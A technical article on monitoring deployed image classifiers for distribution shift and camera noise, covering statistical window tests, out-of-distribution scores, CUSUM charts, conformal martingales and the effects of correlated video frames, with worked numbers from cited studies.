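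On the retail data, which had 137.5 million rows, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm at every position in the stream, with or without a simulated change. Two columns of identification numbers caused the alarms. The software had drawn the reference and live samples in different ways, and the values in these columns differed between them by a distance of about 0.20, compared with only 0.06 for the simulated change. Pullu and colleagues did not determine whether the identification numbers or the difference in sampling contributed more.

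A camera that prints the date and time into each frame could cause the same problem. The timestamp pixels differ between the reference set and every live window, and with the Bonferroni correction a single such pixel is enough to trigger an alarm. An engineer should mask these pixels and choose reference and live frames by the same rule. If the reference set contained every hundredth frame of a week and the window contained 500 frames in a row, the two would differ even if the camera had not changed.

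The retail study also presents a faster form of MMD. This version converts each observation into a few hundred random wave-like features, averages these for each group and measures the distance between the averages. Because it doesn't compare all pairs of observations, its computing time grows in proportion to the sample size rather than its square. On the image benchmark, it detected shifts about as well as ordinary MMD, and its false-alarm rate in 60 comparisons without a shift was consistent with 5%.

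Another fast method did much worse in those comparisons. It averages the Wasserstein distance over many random directions and raises an alarm above a fixed value of 0.05. Depending on the sample size, it gave false alarms in 50% to 100% of the comparisons without a shift. The statistic did follow strong changes in the retail data, so the problem was largely the fixed threshold, as it often is with PSI.

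### Checking whether a detected shift is harmful

A sensitive test will also detect benign shifts, which don't reduce a model's accuracy. For example, Rabanser and colleagues used COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects on a turntable, to train a classifier on views from 0° to 175° and test it on views from 180° to 355°. Their shift tests correctly detected a difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

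More surprisingly, the tests also found a shift between MNIST's original training and test sets, which researchers have always treated as interchangeable. Many of the most unusual test images showed the digit 6, and the sixes in the training set turned out to lean slightly further to the right. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the sixes alone gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. This shift did not harm accuracy either.

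To separate harmful shifts from benign ones, Rabanser and colleagues obtain correct labels for the images that the live-versus-reference classifier most confidently assigns to the live set, then measure the deployed model's accuracy on them. They count the shift as harmful if this accuracy is lower than on the reference set by more than the user tolerates. They report that this requires labels for 0.1% to 1% of the live images, or 10 to 100 images in a window of 10,000.

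That makes the check practical, but it can't reliably detect small drops in accuracy. If the model is right on 90% of images, its accuracy on a sample of 100 has a standard error of 3 percentage points. A drop to 75% would be obvious, but a drop to 87% would be hard to distinguish from random variation. With 10 labelled images, the standard error is more than 9 points.

The selection also biases the result. Suppose a fault makes a tenth of the images noisy, and the model's accuracy is 60% on those and 95% on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%, but if the classifier finds the noisy images reliably, the check returns about 60%. This result helps diagnose the fault because it shows how badly the model copes with noisy images, but it greatly underestimates overall accuracy. To estimate that, the engineer should also label a few randomly chosen images.

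Monitoring softmax outputs requires no labels, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can miss noise that causes errors because it compares only the distribution of the outputs over a whole window. For example, if noise makes the model classify ten 3s as 8s and ten 8s as 3s with the same confidence as before, the distribution stays the same and the model makes 20 additional errors. If noise leaves the outputs for every image unchanged, the model makes the same predictions as before and no alert is needed.

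## Scoring single images

A window test cannot run until the window is full, and one bad frame hardly affects its result. A single image can be scored as soon as it arrives. The noise estimators described earlier produce one such score. Most others come from research on out-of-distribution detection, which looks for any image that does not fit the training data, whatever the reason.

### AUROC and FPR95

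Researchers compare scores by computing each one on a set of normal images and a set of shifted images. Suppose a high score means that an image is unusual. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is then the probability that a randomly chosen shifted image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The curve plots the share of shifted images detected against the share of normal images wrongly flagged as the threshold for flagging an image changes. AUROC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance performance. A value near 0 means that the score separates the two groups almost perfectly but in the wrong direction, with shifted images scoring lower than normal ones.

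AUROC covers all thresholds, but a monitor has to use one. FPR95 is the share of normal images flagged (the false-positive rate) when the threshold is set to detect 95% of shifted images. Some papers instead set the threshold to accept 95% of normal images and report the share of shifted images that pass as normal. The two versions are equal if both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width. If the means of those curves are one standard deviation apart, AUROC is 0.76 and FPR95 is 74%.

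A camera monitor needs a much stricter threshold. At 30 frames a second, a threshold that flags 1% of normal images produces 18 false alarms a minute, and the score in this example would detect only 9% of the shifted images at that threshold.

### What noise does to four common scores

The maximum softmax probability is the largest probability that a classifier assigns to any class, and a monitor flags images for which it is low. The classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. With three classes and logits of 5, 1 and 1, the largest probability is 0.96. If noise reduces the top class's lead from 4 to 2, the largest probability falls to 0.79. But noise can also make a wrong class lead by 4, and then the largest probability is 0.96 again. Noise usually lowers this score, but the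 monitor misses confident errors, and it can also miss weak noise, which barely changes the logits.

The Mahalanobis distance uses the network's internal features instead of its output. If f is the list of features for an image, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features within a class, the score is

M = minimum over classes c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

M is a squared distance that gives more weight to deviations in directions where training images vary little. If the D features are Gaussian, M averages D across normal images, with a standard deviation of √(2D). For 512 features, that is 512 ± 32. Suppose noise increases the variance in every direction by 10% (a noise ratio ρ of 0.1) and the nearest class stays the same. M then rises by 51, or 1.6 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.87. A window test on one feature would need thousands of images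 to detect the same change, whereas M combines 512 small changes in one image. Real features have heavier tails, so the separation would be smaller in practice.

Noise can also reduce the distance. If it hides the patterns the network responds to, the features may vary less than usual. Shrinking the deviations by 5% lowers M by 50, which cancels the rise in the example. A monitor that flags only large distances would accept an image exactly at a class average, even though its distance of 0 is far below that of any normal image.

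Reconstruction error is the difference between an image and a copy that a generative model produces from a compressed or degraded version of it. An autoencoder cannot fit random noise into its compressed version, so it returns a smoother picture and the noise remains in the difference. If the typical error on clean images is 10 grey levels, noise of 5 grey levels raises it only to √(100 + 25) = 11.2, while noise of 20 raises it to 22. The error rises less with a flexible model, which may copy some of the noise. Blur lowers the error because it removes fine detail that the autoencoder could not reproduce.

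Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) measured both effects on CIFAR-10 in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* A variational autoencoder, scored partly on structural similarity, had an AUROC of 0.64 for the mildest Gaussian noise, 0.98 for the strongest Gaussian noise, and 0.10 for the strongest Gaussian blur.

They also tested a diffusion model, which adds noise to an image in steps and learns to remove it again. For the mildest noise, the AUROC was 0.76 when the model restored images from step 20 of 1,000, and 0.54 when it restored them from step 150 and the error measure was slightly different. A model that starts from a more degraded image has to generate more of the picture, so it reconstructs normal images poorly too.

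A generative model can also provide a likelihood, which measures how well an image fits the distribution of the training data. A normalizing flow computes it exactly. The flow converts an image x into a list of numbers z through reversible steps, and training makes these numbers follow a standard bell curve p_Z. The score is

log p(x) = log p_Z(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|

where the last term corrects for how much the steps stretch or squeeze the space around x. Noise makes neighbouring pixels harder to predict from one another, so the likelihood falls. By the same bell-curve model as above, a 10% rise in the variance of all 3,072 numbers in a small colour image lowers log p by 154. Its standard deviation across normal images is 39, so the drop is 3.9 standard deviations.

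Blur and low contrast make pixels more predictable, which raises an image's likelihood above normal. This can happen because normal images are not the likeliest ones. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the likeliest single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, even though that sequence will practically never occur. A monitor that flags only low likelihoods therefore detects noise but misses blur.

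### CovariateFlow

Viviers and colleagues designed CovariateFlow to detect changes in image quality. It smooths each image with a Gaussian filter one pixel wide and subtracts the result from the original, leaving the fine detail. A normalizing flow then learns the likelihood of the detail given the smoothed image. This suits camera noise, because photon noise depends on brightness and the smoothed image shows how bright each area is. The network trains only on clean images and has fewer than a million parameters.

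Because likelihood alone misses blur, Viviers and colleagues add a second score, the size G of the gradient of log p with respect to the pixels. It errs in the opposite direction, detecting blur but rating noisy images as more normal than clean ones. Their normalized score distance combines both:

NSD = |log p − μ_L|/s_L + |G − μ_G|/s_G

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of each score on normal images. The absolute values make the test two-sided, so an unusually high likelihood counts as much as an unusually low one.

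The table gives AUROC for Gaussian noise and blur at selected severities. GLOW is a general-purpose normalizing flow that models the whole image. ImageNet200 consists of photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, here at 64 × 64 pixels.

| Score | CIFAR-10, noise 1 | CIFAR-10, noise 5 | CIFAR-10, blur 5 | ImageNet200, noise 1 | ImageNet200, noise 2 | ImageNet200, noise 3 | ImageNet200, noise 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
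| Diffusion model, reconstruction from step 20 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GLOW, likelihood | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CovariateFlow, likelihood | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| CovariateFlow, gradient | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| CovariateFlow, NSD | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

On CIFAR-10, likelihood separated noisy from clean images perfectly even at severity 1, which is σ = 0.04 (10 grey levels) in the usual code for small images. CovariateFlow with NSD did almost as well and also detected strong blur. Over all 19 corruptions and five severities, it had the highest average AUROC of the methods tested, 0.75, compared with 0.58 for CovariateFlow's likelihood alone.

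CovariateFlow's results look much worse on ImageNet200, where detection with NSD was no better than chance at severity 1 and slightly worse than chance at severity 2. A likely reason is that the corrupted files lost some detail in preparation, for example through extra resizing or JPEG compression. With likelihood alone, the AUROC for noisy images at severity 1 was 0.29, so CovariateFlow usually gave them a higher likelihood than clean images, which added noise alone should not cause. Slightly brightened images also usually got a higher likelihood (AUROC 0.25), although brightening hardly changes fine detail.

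If so, the noise first lowered the likelihood back to its normal range and then, at higher severities, pushed it below that range. A two-sided score is smallest in the middle of the range, which would explain the dip at severity 2. A camera with a slightly blurred lens and a noisy sensor could go undetected for the same reason.

Viviers and colleagues recommend plain likelihood if noise is the only shift expected, and CovariateFlow with NSD if the type of shift is unknown. On ImageNet200, GLOW's likelihood detected noise better than NSD at every severity, which supports the first recommendation.

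### When ignoring noise counts as success

Developers build most out-of-distribution detectors to find objects from classes that the model never learned, such as a kangaroo in front of a car whose model was trained on European streets. For that purpose, flagging a grainy photograph of a known class is an error, but it may be correct when the goal is to monitor the camera.

One of the detectors in Viviers and colleagues' comparison shows how a design for unknown classes can hide noise. VAE-FRL, an autoencoder trained to concentrate on the content of images, uses the score

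S = −log p(x) − L(x)

where L is the size of the image after lossless compression, for example as a PNG file. Subtracting L prevents a busy but ordinary picture from looking unusual. Noise lowers log p, which raises the score, but it also makes the compressed file larger, which lowers the score again. For Gaussian noise the second effect was stronger, and the AUROC was between 0.10 and 0.12 at all five severities.

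Reza Averly and Wei-Lun Chao proposed a third aim in 2023, called model-specific out-of-distribution detection. The detector should accept images that the model classifies correctly and reject those it gets wrong, whatever changed in them. This aim comes closest to separating harmful from benign shifts, but the correct decision depends on the model, so the same noisy image may be acceptable for a large network but not for a small one.

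### ImageNet-ES: noise from a real camera

Baek and colleagues tested these aims on the 202,000 camera images of ImageNet-ES. They showed 2,000 photographs on a large screen in a dark room and photographed each one many times, with two ceiling lamps on or off. For the test half, they used every combination of three ISO values, three shutter speeds, three apertures and the two lighting conditions, 54 in total, and also took repeated shots with automatic exposure.

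Five detectors were run on EfficientNet-B0, a small image classifier. One uses the maximum softmax probability as its score. ODIN refines that score by rescaling the logits and slightly altering the image. ReAct caps unusually large activations, and ASH removes most activations. ViM combines the logits with the part of the features that lies outside the main directions of the training data.

The camera images' scores ranged from normal to unusual, so treating all the images as normal or all as shifted led to many errors. Baek and colleagues therefore used the model-specific aim and compared the average score at each setting with the classifier's accuracy. With the maximum softmax probability and ODIN, images looked more normal at settings where accuracy was higher, as they should. This relation was weaker for the three newer methods. ViM even rated images as more normal again as accuracy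 approached zero, possibly because nearly black or white images produce weak activations, which leave little outside the main directions.

ViM and ASH did worst on ImageNet-ES, but ViM did better than the other four methods on five datasets of unknown classes. Baek and colleagues conclude that progress on detecting unknown classes may have made detectors worse at handling changes in image quality.

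The dataset contains real sensor noise but doesn't isolate it from changes in exposure. Across the test settings, ISO varies by a factor of 64, exposure time by 250 and the light admitted by the aperture by about 10. Without clipping, the brightest and darkest settings would differ in brightness by a factor of about 160,000. Many of the errors must come from images that are far too dark or too bright. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that photographing a screen also leaves out the way light falls on real objects.

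Camera settings that people would consider normal can also lower a model's accuracy. EfficientNet-B0 classified 88% of the original photographs correctly but only 51% of those taken with automatic exposure. It reached 84% at the best manual settings.

### Foundation models as monitors for driving

A monitor can take its features from a model other than the deployed one. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) uses vision foundation models, which are large networks trained on very broad image collections. It fits a probability distribution to the features of normal street scenes, mostly from the Cityscapes dataset, and scores a new image by its likelihood under that distribution. This works even if the manufacturer keeps the deployed network secret.

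In this study, FPR95 is the share of shifted images that pass as normal when the monitor accepts 95% of normal ones. The table shows FPR95 for three foundation models, each with a normalizing flow to model the distribution.

| Foundation model | Light synthetic fog | Dense synthetic fog | Synthetic lens flare | Real rain | Real snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (SwinB) | 36% | 0% | 5% | 35% | 4% |
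| CLIP (RN50x64) | 67% | 21% | 47% | 22% | 3% |
| DINOv2 (ViT-L/14) | 88% | 70% | 80% | 67% | 38% |

The results depend heavily on the choice of model. DINOv2 missed most images with dense fog, while Grounding DINO detected all of them. DINOv2 probably did worse because it is trained to produce similar features for differently cropped, coloured and blurred versions of the same picture. That makes it useful for recognising objects but poor at detecting changes in image quality.

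Broad training helped mainly with unfamiliar objects. For artificial objects inserted into street scenes, Grounding DINO reached an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.91 for a network of the same type trained only on ImageNet. For dense fog, however, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet reached 0.92 with a Gaussian mixture as the distribution, compared with 0.85 for CLIP's ResNet-50. GradNorm, a simpler method that measures the size of a gradient inside the deployed network, reached 0.98 for fog but only 0.45 for inserted objects.

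Keser and colleagues also checked whether the score identifies images on which a model makes mistakes. They ran a street-scene segmentation network on images of Indian roads and kept only the quarter that looked most like Cityscapes. The network's mean intersection over union, which measures how well predicted and true regions overlap, rose from 44% to 49%. The score was therefore related to errors, but the gain required discarding three quarters of the images.

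Their main experiments cover weather, night and lens effects, but not sensor noise. Results for fog do not transfer easily to sensor noise, because fog reduces contrast over large areas while noise changes fine detail. Foundation models also usually receive downscaled images, which contain less grain.

### The trade-off between single images and windows

In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) compared both approaches on aerial photographs. They trained classifiers on one collection, RESISC45, and used images of the same classes from two other collections as the shifted data. The accuracy of the smallest network, ResNet-18, fell from 98% to 84% on UCMerced, one of the two shifted collections.

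The paper also tests six single-image scores from the PyTorch-OOD library on the same network and shift. AUROC ranged from 0.71 for ASH to 0.77 for the Mahalanobis distance, and FPR95 ranged from 83% to 88%. The paper does not specify which group FPR95 treats as positive, but the error rate would be unacceptable in practice either way. If shifted images are the positives, a threshold that detects 95% of them would also flag more than four in five normal images. If normal images are the positives, a threshold that accepts 95% of them would miss more than four in five shifted images.

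These figures are for shifts between datasets, and Almansour and Tonguz point out that such shifts combine several causes. The datasets differ in location and in how the images were taken, among other things, so the results don't show how the scores would respond to noise alone.

Two other libraries, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, supplied the statistical tests for windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. Detection generally improved with window size. The Cramér–von Mises test, a relative of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, detected most shifted windows even with 16 images, while NannyML's Hellinger distance needed more images. These detection rates cover only shifted windows, so a test with a high rate could also raise many false alarms on normal data.

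Averaging scores over a window of images makes a shift easier to detect. In the bell-curve model, an AUROC of 0.77 corresponds to means about 1.05 standard deviations apart, which gives a single image a 10% chance of detection at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The average score of 16 independent images has a quarter of the standard deviation of a single score, so the means are 4.2 standard deviations apart and the chance of detection rises to 97%.

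Almansour and Tonguz found that the single-image scores took between 0.15 and 3.7 milliseconds per image and that the window tests generally took longer. Their timings leave out the time needed to fill the window, which can be far longer than the computation. A drone that takes one picture a second needs at least 16 seconds to collect 16 independent images.

Single-image scores are better suited than window averages to detecting rare, severe faults. If one frame in a window of 64 is so noisy that its score lies six standard deviations from normal, a threshold on single-image scores will almost certainly catch it. The same frame moves the window average by only three quarters of that average's standard deviation, which is well within ordinary variation.

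## Deciding when to raise an alarm on a continuous stream

A deployed monitor repeats its test for as long as the camera runs, and every repetition can produce a false alarm. An hourly test at the 5% level produces an average of 1.2 false alarms a day (0.05 × 24), or 438 a year, even if the camera never changes. The same 5% would be acceptable in a study that runs the test once.

Before lowering the level, an engineer has to decide which quantity to limit:

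- The false-alarm rate per test is the level of each single test. At 0.01%, the hourly test would give about 0.9 false alarms a year.
- The average run length is the mean number of tests up to the first false alarm. It equals 1/α for independent tests with rate α. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a page by a maker of statistical software, gives 370 for limits three standard deviations either side of normal. Many false alarms come much sooner than the mean, half of them within the first 257 tests.
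- A whole-deployment bound limits the probability that the monitor ever raises a false alarm, however long it runs.

A constant false-alarm rate per test cannot bound the chance of a false alarm over a whole deployment. At a rate of 0.01% per hourly test, the chance of at least one false alarm is 58% in the first year and over 99.9% in ten years.

### Cumulative sums

A threshold on single windows ignores a window that is slightly too noisy, even if the ten before it were slightly too noisy as well. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up these small excesses:

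S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k), with an alarm when S_t exceeds h

Here z_t is the noise estimate of window t, measured in standard deviations from its normal mean. In the factory camera example, z_t is the window average minus 1.50, divided by 0.06. Subtracting k makes the sum fall during normal operation. The maximum keeps the sum from going below zero, so a long normal period doesn't build up a negative sum that would delay a later alarm.

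With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the values 0.3, 1.4, 0.9, 2.2, 1.8 and 2.0 give sums of 0, 0.9, 1.3, 3.0, 4.3 and 5.8. The sixth window triggers an alarm, although none of the six values exceeds a three-sigma limit.

For these settings, SigmaXL lists an average of 465 windows between false alarms and 10.4 windows to detect a rise of one standard deviation. The first figure is for a two-sided chart, which signals both increases and decreases. JMP's *Statistical Details for Average Run Length* (2026) explains that a formula links one-sided and two-sided run lengths. A chart that signals only increases averages about twice as many windows between false alarms, or 931. With one window an hour, it gives a false alarm about every 39 days and detects the rise in about 10 hours.

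The value of k determines which shifts the chart detects fastest. According to *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of university lecture slides, k should be half the shift to be detected, so k = 0.5 is best for a shift of one standard deviation. With a smaller k, the chart detects weaker shifts faster but strong ones more slowly. The engineer then chooses h to get the desired time between false alarms.

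A fair comparison with a single-window threshold requires equal false-alarm rates. The factory camera's threshold of four standard deviations gives a false alarm about every 31,600 windows, or 3.6 years. A standard approximation for the average run length of a one-sided CUSUM is

(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1)/(2Δ²), with Δ = shift − k and b = h + 1.166

and it gives the same interval for k = 0.5 and h = 8.5. The table shows the average delays for independent, normally distributed windows.

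| Average noise estimate after the fault | Rise in standard deviations | Delay, CUSUM | Delay, single-window threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 grey levels | 1 | 17 hours | 31 days |
| 1.62 | 2 | 6 hours | 44 hours |
| 1.70 | 3.3 | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| 1.92 | 7 | 2 hours | 1 hour |

CUSUM is far better for weak faults, while a single-window threshold is slightly faster for a severe one. Many engineers therefore run both.

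Unlike a sudden fault, slow ageing produces a shift that starts at zero. Suppose the estimate rises by 0.01 standard deviations an hour. If random variation is ignored, the sum starts to grow after 50 hours, when the rise exceeds k, and passes 8.5 after about 91 hours. With the single-window threshold, half of such drifts would still be undetected after 190 hours. A monitor that keeps updating its baseline from recent images may never detect ageing, because the baseline rises with the noise.

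CUSUM is also sensitive to errors in the baseline. A reference week has 168 hourly windows, so even if they are independent, the estimated mean has a standard error of 0.08 times the standard deviation of a single window. If the baseline is too low by that amount, the approximation for h = 5 gives an average of one false alarm every 500 windows instead of every 938.

Starting the sum at h/2 instead of zero after a repair raises the alarm sooner if the fault is still there. According to SigmaXL, this shortens the delay for a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 windows to 6.4, while the two-sided run length without a shift drops only from 465 to 430.

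### Betting against normal operation

A conformal test martingale can bound the probability of a false alarm over the whole deployment without assuming that noise estimates follow a bell curve. It treats monitoring as a series of bets that the images are no longer normal.

1. The monitor computes a score for each new image, such as its noise level.
2. It finds the share p of reference images with a lower score. Like the ranks in *Conformal C2ST*, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 without a shift, so its average is ½. Extra noise pushes it towards 1.
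3. A gambler who starts with 1 unit of money bets that p will be high. Each image multiplies the money by 1 + η(p − ½), where the gambler chooses the stake η before seeing the image.
4. The monitor raises an alarm when the money reaches 1/α.

On normal images the bets are fair, so the gambler's expected amount of money stays at 1. If the gambler had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, stopping there would give an expected amount above 1, which is impossible with fair bets. With a threshold of 20, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, a result known as Ville's inequality. A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its present value. E-processes are a broader class of evidence measures with the same guarantee.

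If η = 1 and noise gives every image p = 0.9, each image multiplies the money by 1.4, and the money reaches 20 after nine images. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes a software package that includes this method, uses α = 0.001 in one example, which makes the threshold 1,000.

The standard method ranks each new image among all images so far. After a fault, noisy images enter this pool and make later ones look normal. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) aims to remove this weakness. A fixed reference set also avoids it, but then p no longer averages exactly ½ on normal images. If the reference images happened to be slightly cleaner than usual, the test could raise an alarm without any fault.

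One remedy is to calculate the probability of each new rank from the earlier ranks. With a single reference image, the first live image has a ½ chance of being noisier than it. If it is, the next live image has a ⅔ chance of being noisier than the reference, because the first result suggests that the reference is unusually clean. The predictive-rank method uses probabilities of this kind, so it needs no allowance for error in the reference set.

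*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) follows earlier work in charging the gambler a fee on every bet instead. The fee covers the largest plausible error in p, which is √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) for n reference images, where δ is the accepted chance that the error is larger. With δ = 5%, the error is 0.14 for 100 images and 0.04 for 1,000. The average p therefore has to exceed 0.64 before betting against a reference set of 100 images becomes profitable, so a monitor with a small reference set may never detect weak noise, however long it runs.

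### Faults that start late

A camera may work normally for months before it fails, and a gambler who keeps betting through those months loses money. With η = 1, a normal image with p = 0.9 followed by one with p = 0.1 multiplies the money by 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. On average, the logarithm of the money falls by 0.045 per normal image. After 1,000 normal images, the gambler would need about 143 images with p = 0.9 to trigger an alarm, instead of the nine needed without those losses.

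Liu and colleagues divide the initial money among many gamblers, one for each possible starting time. Each holds cash until its turn, so the one that starts just after the fault has lost nothing, but it has only a small share of the money. After 8,000 normal images, this share is about one millionth, which lowers the logarithm by 13.7. Constant betting would have lowered it by about 360.

The test used ImageNet images, with the uncertainty (entropy) of an image classifier's predictions as the score. The table shows the median number of noisy images before an alarm, with 1,000 reference images and α = 5%.

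| Method | Noise from the first image | After 1,000 clean images | After 8,000 clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 18 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Earlier method with a fixed reference set | 69 | 85 | 250 |
| Standard method with a growing pool | 76 | 82 | 270 |

Most of the difference in the first column is because the two older methods skip about 50 images before they start betting. The last column shows a real advantage for late faults. But all the noise was at ImageNet-C's highest severity, which for Gaussian noise is σ = 0.38 (97 grey levels), so the experiment doesn't show how quickly the method would detect the weaker noise from a slightly warm sensor. Weak noise may hardly change a classifier's predictions, as the tests on softmax outputs showed.

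In a simulated gradual drift, the average score held steady for 4,000 observations, then rose by 0.015 standard deviations per observation. The new method raised an alarm 88 observations after the drift began, compared with 179 for the earlier fixed-reference method. For a sudden shift of one standard deviation, the new method took 54 observations. A CUSUM with h = 5 takes about 10, but it gives a false alarm every few hundred observations and requires known values for the normal mean and spread.

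None of these methods identifies the type of shift when it raises an alarm. *WATCH* (2025) partly addresses this by adding a martingale on the inputs, which helps distinguish extreme covariate shift from a change in p(y|x).

### Should the guarantee cover one test or the whole deployment?

Jang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential Covariate Shift Detection Using Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, deliberately limit false alarms only for each test. They expect monitors to run for long periods and shifts to start late, come gradually or disappear again. A whole-deployment bound would force the monitor to become stricter over time, and they argue that it could then miss a late shift. One way to obtain such a bound is to run test number t at the level

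α_t = (6/π²) × α/t²

because these levels add up to α over an unlimited number of tests.

Their objection is correct for a small fixed window. Suppose a classifier tries to tell 10 live images from 10 reference images. If there is no shift, the probability that it gets all 20 right or all 20 wrong is about 2 in a million. With α = 1%, α_t is below this probability from the 57th test onwards, so no result could trigger an alarm.

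The stricter schedule reduces sensitivity less when windows are larger. With 100 live and 100 reference images, the classifier must label 119 of the 200 correctly for the result to be significant at a constant 1% level. After a year of hourly tests under the stricter schedule, it would need 146. The monitor could still detect strong noise, but it would miss shifts for which the classifier labels only 65% of images correctly.

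Liu and colleagues weaken the objection further, because their method has no fixed window and can collect evidence until it is sufficient. They also prove that some extra delay is unavoidable. With a whole-deployment bound, every method has an expected delay of at least the order of ln(t/α)/D for some fault that starts between times t and 2t, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the noisy scores from the normal ones. This delay grows without limit, but only logarithmically, so multiplying the time in service by ten adds about 2.3/D observations.

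The better guarantee depends on how disruptive an alarm is. If a technician spends five minutes checking the camera, the number of alarms per month matters most, and a run length describes it directly. A whole-deployment bound is more useful if one alarm grounds a fleet of drones.

Jang and colleagues' monitor is a classifier two-sample test on features from ResNet152. The monitor tests the classifier on each new batch of ten images before training it on that batch, so no images have to be set aside. With Gaussian noise at severity 2 (σ = 0.12, or 31 grey levels) in every image, the monitor reached an 80% detection rate after 180 images. Two versions that reserved images for testing needed 310 and 350. A method with a learned kernel needed 110, but its false-alarm rate was about 2% per test instead of the intended 1%.

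The monitor's false-alarm rate stayed between 0.75% and 0.99%, which the researchers call manageable. With a test after every ten images, that still means about one false alarm per 1,000 images. A camera that captures a new scene every five seconds would raise one every 83 minutes on average, though the alarms would tend to cluster because neighbouring windows overlap.

### Why video frames are not independent

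Consecutive video frames show nearly the same scene, so their noise estimates share the same error from texture. Suppose the estimate follows a first-order autoregressive model, in which each deviation from the mean is r times the previous one plus a new random term. For a long sequence, n frames carry about as much information on the mean as

n × (1 − r)/(1 + r)

independent ones. With r = 0.99, the 1,800 frames that a camera records in a minute at 30 frames a second are worth only 9.

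The standard error of the average is then 14 times larger than the formula for independent frames suggests. A one-sided test that ignores this and aims for a 5% false-alarm rate would raise false alarms in about 45% of windows. CUSUM can raise one even sooner if it treats every frame as an independent observation. If a stretch of gravel raises the estimate by two standard deviations, the sum grows by 1.5 per frame and passes the threshold h = 5 on the fourth frame, after about an eighth of a second.

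Martingales have the same problem. Their guarantee requires each bet to be fair given everything seen before, but after a frame of gravel, the next p-value will probably be high.

**Block sampling** reduces the dependence. The engineer divides the video into blocks and uses one frame or the average from each. At r = 0.99, frames ten seconds apart have a correlation of 0.05. Averages of adjacent ten-second blocks have a correlation of 0.22, because the end of one block is close to the start of the next. One-minute blocks reduce this correlation to 0.03. Block averages keep more information than single frames, but they need longer blocks to be nearly independent.

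Real drives don't follow such a simple model. A road surface may last for an hour, and rain may last all day. The safest approach is to run the complete monitor on recorded drives without faults, raise the threshold h until false alarms are rare enough, and then check it on other drives. Each drive should be used for only one of these steps, since splitting neighbouring frames between them would make the check too optimistic.

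If false alarms occur at random and none appear in T hours, the 95% upper confidence limit on their rate is about 3/T. Showing that a monitor raises fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 hours therefore takes about 3,000 hours of driving video without one.

### One image per episode

Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, avoid correlated frames in a warning system for robots by using one random image from each episode, such as one taxi run of an aircraft. A neural network receives the new image and an older one in random order and predicts which is newer. Without a shift, it is right half the time. After n episodes with S correct predictions, the martingale is

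M = e^S / (½ + e/2)^n

A correct prediction multiplies M by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54. The system raises an alarm when M reaches 100, which limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. After each prediction, the network also trains on the new image.

Luo and colleagues tested the system in a flight simulator where an aircraft used a camera to taxi along a runway. The network was trained on morning and afternoon images, and the shift was the change to evening. The system raised an alarm after 14.45 taxi runs on average and missed no shifts in 100 trials. A standard conformal martingale took 161.18 runs on average and missed 34 shifts, while a version that used features from a trained network took 37.44 and missed one. In 300 trials without a shift, the new system raised two false alarms.

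In another test, a floating robot used a camera to approach a docking target. White strips covered a little more of the target after each episode. The alarm came at episode 21, and the robot first failed at episode 30. The other two methods gave no warning before the failure.

The average of 14.45 is close to the minimum of 13, the number of consecutive correct predictions needed for M to reach 100. Weaker shifts would be much harder to detect because the logarithm of M grows on average only if the network is right more than 62% of the time. The system could therefore miss faint noise that the network recognises in 60% of episodes. A long normal period before the shift would also delay the alarm. After 100 normal episodes, the logarithm of M has typically fallen by 12, and a perfect network would then need about 44 episodes instead of 13. The evening experiment doesn't show this effect because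 the shift began as soon as monitoring did.

None of these tests involved sensor noise. Waiting for 15 taxi runs is acceptable for a fault that develops over weeks, but a sensor that fails during a run needs a faster monitor. According to the paper, the system isn't meant to trigger emergency action within an episode.

### Choosing the window length

A longer window detects weaker noise but responds later. If a fault raises the score by d standard deviations, averaging the score over m independent images detects it with probability Φ(d√m − 3.09) when the false-alarm rate is 0.1% per window. Detecting the fault with 90% probability requires d = 4.37/√m. A fault starts on average halfway through a window, so the first completely noisy window ends about one and a half window lengths after the fault starts. The table assumes one independent image every five seconds and windows that don't overlap.

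| Images per window | Smallest rise detected with 90% power | Time to the end of the first completely noisy window | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.98 standard deviations | 2.5 minutes | 0.86 |
| 80 | 0.49 | 10 minutes | 0.22 |
| 320 | 0.24 | 40 minutes | 0.05 |

Strong noise can trigger an alarm before the window is completely noisy.

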